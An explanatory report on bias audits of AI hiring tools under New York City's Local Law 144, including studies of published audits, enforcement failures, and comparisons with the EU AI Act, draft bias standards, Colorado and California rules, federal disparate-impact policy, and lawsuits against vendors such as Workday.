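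Because an impact ratio can change with the threshold, the scoring rate is a poor guide to what happens when an employer interviews only the top scorers. Equal shares of men and women could score above the median even if most of the top scorers were men. The city had first proposed comparing the groups' average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because neither compares the groups across the whole range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which conducts audits under the law.

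### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of position. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool stays in use.

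Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few records, and the researchers could not identify the data in the remaining 9%. Some of the test data had no connection to the tool's behaviour. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same scoring rate, so the tool would have looked fair however it treated real applicants. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

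An auditor using historical data may combine records from several employers and several kinds of job, which can hide disparities, as it did in the pymetrics data. Readers of these audits usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by the vendor HireVue contained some identical figures, probably because they drew on the same analysis.

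Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This does not mean that half the tools had an adverse impact, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a low ratio for a small group may be due to chance. Wright and colleagues had earlier examined 13 reports and found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. The two findings are compatible. With about 30 ratios per report, nine low ratios scattered at random would put at least one in about half of the reports.

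All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, or race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

The researchers also found that 54% of audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. Dividing by a lower rate makes every group look better. If the highest rate is 60% but the auditor divides by 50%, a group with a rate of 42% gets a ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.70.

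Many audits also lacked basic information. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not find the job the tool was used for. Some companies still made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, where Lam and colleagues work, rated a tool "passed" even though most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Lam and colleagues explain that the firm's criteria cover governance and risk assessment as well as the ratios. But Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a "failed" verdict.

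### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report only how many there were.

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, and another 300 applicants have not stated their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.90. To see how far such a ratio could be from the truth, Gerchick and colleagues took one group at a time and assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it. If the group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants, then

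s/(a + x) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

At the lower limit, the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and at the upper limit it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the highest group's published rate gives the range for the impact ratio. In the example, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 450/1,300 (34.6%) to 750/1,300 (57.7%), which puts the ratio between 0.69 and 1.15. For a very small group, the range is almost useless. If the tool selected ten of a group's 20 known members and there were 300 unknown applicants, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 3% to 97%.

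Among audits that reported the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in this extreme case. The researchers then assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 150 of the 300 would be women, so the women's selection rate would be at least 450/1,150 (39.1%) and the ratio at least 0.78. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

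The 70% figure means that the published data could rule out a ratio below 0.8 in at most 30% of cases, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on an audit as proof. The 28% figure is based on a more plausible split of the unknown applicants, who are unlikely to all belong to one group. But it assumes that people in every group withhold their race or sex equally often, which the researchers considered unlikely after reviewing the literature.

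Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools have an adverse impact. Even the 28% allows for the possibility that the tool rejected every unknown member of the group. But the calculation leaves the other groups' rates unchanged. If the tool had rejected the 150 unknown women and selected the 150 unknown men, the women's ratio would be 0.69 instead of 0.78.

Auditors usually know what the tool decided about the unknown applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues want them to publish those decisions, but this would only partly help. If the tool selected 141 of the 300, the ratio would be 0.91 if all 141 were women, but still 0.69 if they were all men and the 159 rejected applicants were all women.

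### Employers who publish nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might still be waiting for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it chose not to publish or that the students could not find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails,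 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

Employers have this much discretion because the definition depends on how much weight recruiters give the tool. Two employers can use the same vendor's model, and only one may need an audit. Outsiders can't check how recruiters weigh a score, and applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law does not apply.

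Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants sue, and one interviewee with experience at a vendor told Groves that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight". Fines for a single violation that lasted all year would total at most $547,500, but a discrimination case can cost much more. Some auditors said they had completed audits that their clients then kept private. The published ratios are therefore probably better than is typical of the tools in use.

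### Access, payment and independence

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or knew the system well. Most thought calculating the ratios was easy but getting the data was hard. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and isn't legally required to hand them over. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked their access.

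Some employers had never collected data on race or sex and concluded that their tools could not be biased. Auditors sometimes guessed these characteristics from names, although the city's rules forbid it. One interviewee described a company that had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are, so its selection rates could not be used to measure how the tool treated women.

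The rules give little guidance on choosing the data. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different results for the same employer.

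Local Law 144 defines an independent auditor as one with no financial stake in the employer or the tool's success. But the client chooses and pays the auditor, and many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Two thought that payment might threaten their independence. Some firms sold advice on reducing bias along with the audit. Two interviewees, who prepared companies for audits but did not call themselves auditors, said this wider consulting was more lucrative than audits. A firm that hopes to sell a client more work has a reason to avoid unfavorable findings. The law has no list of services that auditors are banned from selling to the companies they audit, as there is for financial auditors. Some employers had asked another department of their own company to do the audit and called it independent.

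Some auditors defended closer relationships with clients. One said that helping clients improve their records made a better audit possible. That is a good reason to provide the help, but a separate firm could do it. Several interviewees already worked this way, preparing clients for an audit and leaving the verdict to someone else.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to the summary in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,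 NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one test caller to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts audits under the law and produced the HireVue audits with the identical figures.

The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. (One company can have several violations, so the number of companies involved may be lower.) City staff had not used their own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

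The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, the groups that produced the studies by Wright and Gerchick. All 32 had already published an audit, so the review could not show whether other employers were ignoring the law. And few people will complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

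The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and interviews and demonstrations of tools during investigations. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to search for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the department lacked the power to act without a complaint, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

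In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as the notable development under the law. Local Law 25 of 2026, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

### The case for the law

The law's defenders can point first to the data it made public. Regulators normally see an employer's selection rates only after someone complains, and before 2023 the public almost never saw them. Gerchick and colleagues could build an open dataset of 116 audits only because the law made employers publish them. Because the reports were public, researchers could also discover random test data and missing applicants, faults that could have gone unnoticed if the audits had been private.

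The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly supported the law's aim, though they thought it worked badly. Some welcomed having one prescribed calculation. Others said the audits had led clients to document their systems and discuss bias for the first time. One compared the law to the first pancake in a batch, which always fails but has to come before the better ones.

Later rules could easily fix many of the faults. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, a standard format, permanent copies of old reports, and ranges that allow for missing data. They also want auditors to compare groups at every score, not only at the median. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) draws lessons for other cities and states from building software that automates these audits.

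Changing who decides whether the law applies would be harder. A register would not help if employers could still declare themselves exempt. Legislators could instead cover any tool that scores or filters applicants, however much weight recruiters give the result. Civil-society groups made a similar request while the city was drafting its rules, asking it to drop the "substantially assists" condition. Vendors and employers argued for keeping the condition because they thought the law was already too broad and burdensome.

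Groves would go further and bar vendors from selling a tool that fails a specified test. This would give audits consequences, but it would also give vendors a much stronger incentive to get a good ratio, which the present rules would let them do by choosing favourable records or leaving out applicants of unknown race. A pass mark would therefore do little good unless legislators also decided who selects the data and how to count people whose race or sex is missing.

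## What other laws accept as evidence of fairness

New York City requires employers to publish an impact ratio but sets no pass mark. Most other lawmakers ask for different evidence, such as technical documents, an explanation to the applicant or a justification in court. The table shows the legal position as of early December 2026.

| Law | Evidence | Who supplies it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
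| EU AI Act (hiring, credit, education and welfare systems, from December 2027) | Documents on how the company looked for bias and reduced it | The developer, assessing itself | It may sell the system |
| US federal job-discrimination law | A disparity, then proof that the practice is related to the job | The applicant, then the employer | The employer wins or loses the case |
| Colorado's 2026 act (from January 2027) | Information for the applicant and a human review | The organisation using the system | The state attorney general can act against violations |
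| California's employment rules | Results of any bias tests | Either side in a lawsuit | The tests help or hurt the employer's defence |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A published impact ratio | An independent auditor | The employer may use the tool |

### The European Union's rules on biased data

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats systems as high-risk if they help make certain important decisions about people, including those on jobs, credit, education and welfare. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system is called a deployer.

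The current text on data, the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is intended to be used, and must take account of the place and setting of that use. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure. A provider that took these duties seriously might have noticed that medical costs were a poor stand-in for medical need, or that applicants in a new region had less experience. But the article doesn't specify a fairness measure or threshold, so it does not settle whether an impact ratio of 0.6 is acceptable.

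These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for hiring and the other uses above, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will oversee assessments.

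Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years by making no significant changes to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The same regulation eases one of auditors' most common problems, missing data on protected groups. European data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health (but not sex or age). Providers of high-risk systems may use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. The regulation extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

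The permission applies only if no other party has access to the data and the organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias. These conditions protect the people the data describe, but they seem to make an outside audit harder, because an auditor could not take a copy and a later auditor could not repeat the test. Without handing over a copy, the organisation can still run the auditor's tests itself and return the totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who investigated Smart Check. The auditor then has to trust the organisation to run them honestly.

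### Providers assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring, credit, education and welfare systems do this themselves, without an outside body. In the procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its development process matches that documentation. In Lam and colleagues' terms, this is an internal audit.

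Of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an assessment by a notified body. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies exist.

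A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider that retrains its model every week according to a documented plan might never have to repeat the assessment, although each new version could treat groups differently.

Monitoring after sale is supposed to catch such changes. According to the law firm CMS, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check whether it still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, only three months before the duties start for hiring tools.

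Equality bodies, the public watchdogs that handle discrimination complaints, will be able to obtain a provider's documents through the authority that supervises the market. This could help them considerably. In the Dutch case against Meta, the complainants had only the results of a few adverts they had bought themselves.

### How a technical standard becomes legal evidence

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the EU AI Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. A provider can use other methods but must justify them itself.

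The presumption applies to the AI Act, not to discrimination law. An employer could buy a system that meets every standard and still lose a case brought by a rejected applicant, because the court would ask whether the system put her group at an unjustified disadvantage.

*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), by two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, describes the first standard to reach this stage. The Official Journal published the standard's reference on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is how a company organises and documents its work. A company can have an excellent quality system and still use a poor bias test, so conformity with the standard is weak evidence of fairness.

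The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission requested it to support the Act's duties on data, and the public could comment on it from October. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the standard would require the provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, the provider would choose a fairness measure, justify the choice and set its tolerance for error before testing. The provider would record all this in a "bias profile" as part of the technical documentation.

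The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure at once. It also puts the burden on the provider to show that the system is acceptable, as in an equivalence test. These are good rules. A company that must fix its measure and tolerance in advance cannot run ten tests and then choose the most favorable one.

But the provider still sets the tolerance. Suppose a model selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The parity gap is eight percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 to 11.7. The model would pass with a tolerance of 12 points and fail with a tolerance of five.

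The draft requires tests of the data and of the system's output, but only recommends tests of what happens to people in the real world. If recruiters turned down most of the women a tool recommended, the required tests would not detect it.

### Who should decide what counts as fair

Napolitano objects that this arrangement lets companies decide what fairness means. The people affected have no right to know in advance which measure a provider chose, why, or how much disparity it considers acceptable. The provider shares the bias profile only with the authorities, so a rejected applicant cannot challenge a badly chosen tolerance that she does not know exists.

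Critics can also cite the draft's official description. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Read literally, this might exclude a disparity that neither company minded, though that reading is probably too narrow because the Act itself requires providers to look for unlawful discrimination. Still, companies do defend disparities as intended. Napolitano recounts that Meta told the French watchdog that its algorithm looks for the people most interested in an advert, and compared this with a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine. By that criterion, showing mechanic jobs almost entirely to men could be a success, but the watchdog found it to be discrimination.

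*Standardised bias?* raises the related question of whether standards bodies should settle matters of fundamental rights. Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail to these unelected bodies. They do take outside comments. For example, the European Trade Union Confederation proposed more guidance on reducing bias after reading the working draft circulated in March.

There are still strong reasons to let the choice of measure and threshold depend on context. The main measures conflict when base rates differ between groups, and the harm from each kind of mistake depends on the decision. Selection rates may be a sensible focus for a hiring tool, but they would have misled an auditor of the health model that predicted costs. A single measure and threshold for hiring, credit and welfare would be wrong for at least some of them. Napolitano herself accepts that no single answer is right.

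The disagreement is therefore about who chooses the fairness measure and who can see that choice. Legislators could let providers choose a measure for each use and still require them to publish the measure, the tolerance and their reasons. Providers would object less to this than to publishing the results, because those results could help people sue them. An outside assessor could also check whether the reasons make sense, but the Act requires outside assessment for few of the systems that make decisions about people.

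### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. The law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It defined such discrimination to include unlawful differential treatment and unlawful impact. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), companies also had to run a risk management programme, carry out annual impact assessments and inform consumers.

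The 2024 act would have made this paperwork useful in court. If a company met the act's requirements, the court would have had to presume that it had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Colorado's presumption would have depended on carrying out the steps in the act, while the EU's depends on conforming to a published standard, and neither requires a particular impact ratio.

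The act never took effect. Companies opposed it, the governor had reservations, and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court, and the Justice Department intervened in the case. On 14 May Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The new Automated Decision-Making Technology Act covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants looser rules, describes some of the act's requirements. Companies must disclose the types and sources of personal data they used, and any human reviewer must be trained and have authority to override the decision.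 These duties can help someone whom a tool rejected because of a mistake in her record, but they would not show her whether the tool rejects women more often than men.

The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October go further in some respects. They would let applicants see the score or ranking the tool gave them. If enough applicants compared scores, they could do a rough audit themselves, though volunteers would not be a random sample.

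The draft also addresses a weakness in New York City's law, which leaves employers to decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool. It presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about a person and then made a decision consistent with it. A company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that a reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool for her own reasons would trigger the presumption. That is true, but the company can record those reasons, while the applicant has no way to learn them.

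It is unclear how soon any of this will matter. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit, which might also affect the January date even though it began as a challenge to the repealed act.

### The federal dispute over disparate impact

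The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that gives the impact ratio its legal importance. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws to the extent that they impose this liability. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, the source of the four-fifths rule, conflict with Title VII, the main job-discrimination statute.

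In September the attorneys general of 14 states replied with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The states included Massachusetts, New York, California, Illinois and New Mexico, but not Colorado. The attorneys general argue that disparate-impact liability is longstanding and constitutional, and that it can also expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. They add that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress or change the protections in state law.

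The states are right on that last point, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Courts can also disagree with the Office of Legal Counsel. But the states' guidance does not bind courts either, and the states acknowledge in it that it creates no new rights or obligations.

The dispute therefore affects who will act on a low impact ratio more than it affects the ratio's legal status. Federal agencies can demand an employer's records and investigate at public expense. If they stop, applicants have to bring their own cases, usually without knowing how many people in each group the employer rejected. State agencies can investigate some of these cases under their own laws, so a ratio of 0.7 could lead to an investigation in one state and go unnoticed in another.

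Even if liability requires a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, as in the federal government's narrower reading, a large, unexplained disparity could still be part of the evidence. But a ratio of 0.78 would probably carry little weight, and the employer's intentions would matter much more.

Employers also risk liability if they discard a test because of its racial results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. An employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. If courts narrow disparate-impact liability, fewer employers will be able to meet that standard.

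The Court added that, before using a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. This suggests that an employer takes less legal risk by auditing a model before deployment and removing an irrelevant penalty for career breaks, a change that helps both men and women, than by changing people's results afterwards to reach a ratio of 0.8.

The wording of an audit report matters more when the legal test may change. A statement that a system complies with the Uniform Guidelines will mean little if the EEOC rescinds them. A report that gives the selection rates, the ratio between them and its margin of error will still be useful whichever legal test a court applies.

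### Whether a good audit protects an employer

A good overall ratio is not a complete defence even under the traditional doctrine. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates, and argued that the final result favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that those who had failed the exam could still sue, because the law protects individuals and not only groups. An employer whose hiring model screens out women at the first stage therefore could not defend it by showing that recruiters evened out the overall ratio later.

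PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California's regulators apply existing discrimination law in full to automated hiring. Their employment regulations, in force since October 2025, explicitly make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to any available defence. The regulations refer to the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them.

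A court can therefore weigh testing as evidence, but testing is not a safe harbour that ends the case. Suppose one employer has a two-year-old audit that pooled all its jobs and found a ratio of 0.9. Another tested each job separately last month, found a ratio of 0.7 for one of them and replaced the model. The second employer probably has the better defence, despite its lower ratio.

California's approach weakens the incentive to avoid testing that exists under New York City's law, where employers fear that a published ratio will be used against them. A Californian employer that finds a disparity and ignores it has created evidence that can be used against it, but an employer that never tests also runs a legal risk. The drawback is that employers cannot know beforehand how much testing will satisfy a court.

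According to Mills, Connecticut's discrimination law has stated explicitly since October 2026 that using an automated system is not a defence.

California's SB 813, which became law in 2026, also provides for the state to certify independent organisations that verify AI companies' safety claims. Mills describes it as the first such state law. State certification could address the weakness that Groves and colleagues found in New York, where employers chose and paid auditors whom nobody had vetted. But a claim that a model is safe is different from a claim that it treats applicants fairly, so certification under SB 813 should not by itself count as evidence that a hiring tool is fair.

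### When the applicant sues the vendor

Job applicants usually sue the employer, but the vendor often built the model and holds the data. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in California in February 2023, tests whether applicants can sue the vendor as well. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability, and that companies using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

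Title VII covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent because employers had allegedly delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join.

In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the claims then in dispute, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). She also held that California's discrimination law could apply to jobs in other states if the alleged discrimination originated in Workday's operations in California. These rulings allow the applicants to try to prove that the software discriminates, but none is a finding that it does.

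If vendors can be liable, it becomes harder to choose which decisions to count together. In a claim against one employer, the natural evidence is the selection rates for the job in question, but a claim against a vendor might rely on a pattern across hundreds of employers. In the pymetrics data, the pooled figures hid disparities in individual positions. A vendor would want to present the pooled figures, while applicants would want the results for each position, which they can probably get only if a court orders the vendor to disclose them.

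A fairness audit would not help a vendor against every claim. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, applicants argue that a vendor that compiles data on people and scores them is a consumer reporting agency, like a company that produces credit reports. The vendor would then have to tell applicants about the reports and let them dispute mistakes. Mills notes that this claim does not depend on whether the scores discriminate, so even an impact ratio of 1.0 would not be a defense.
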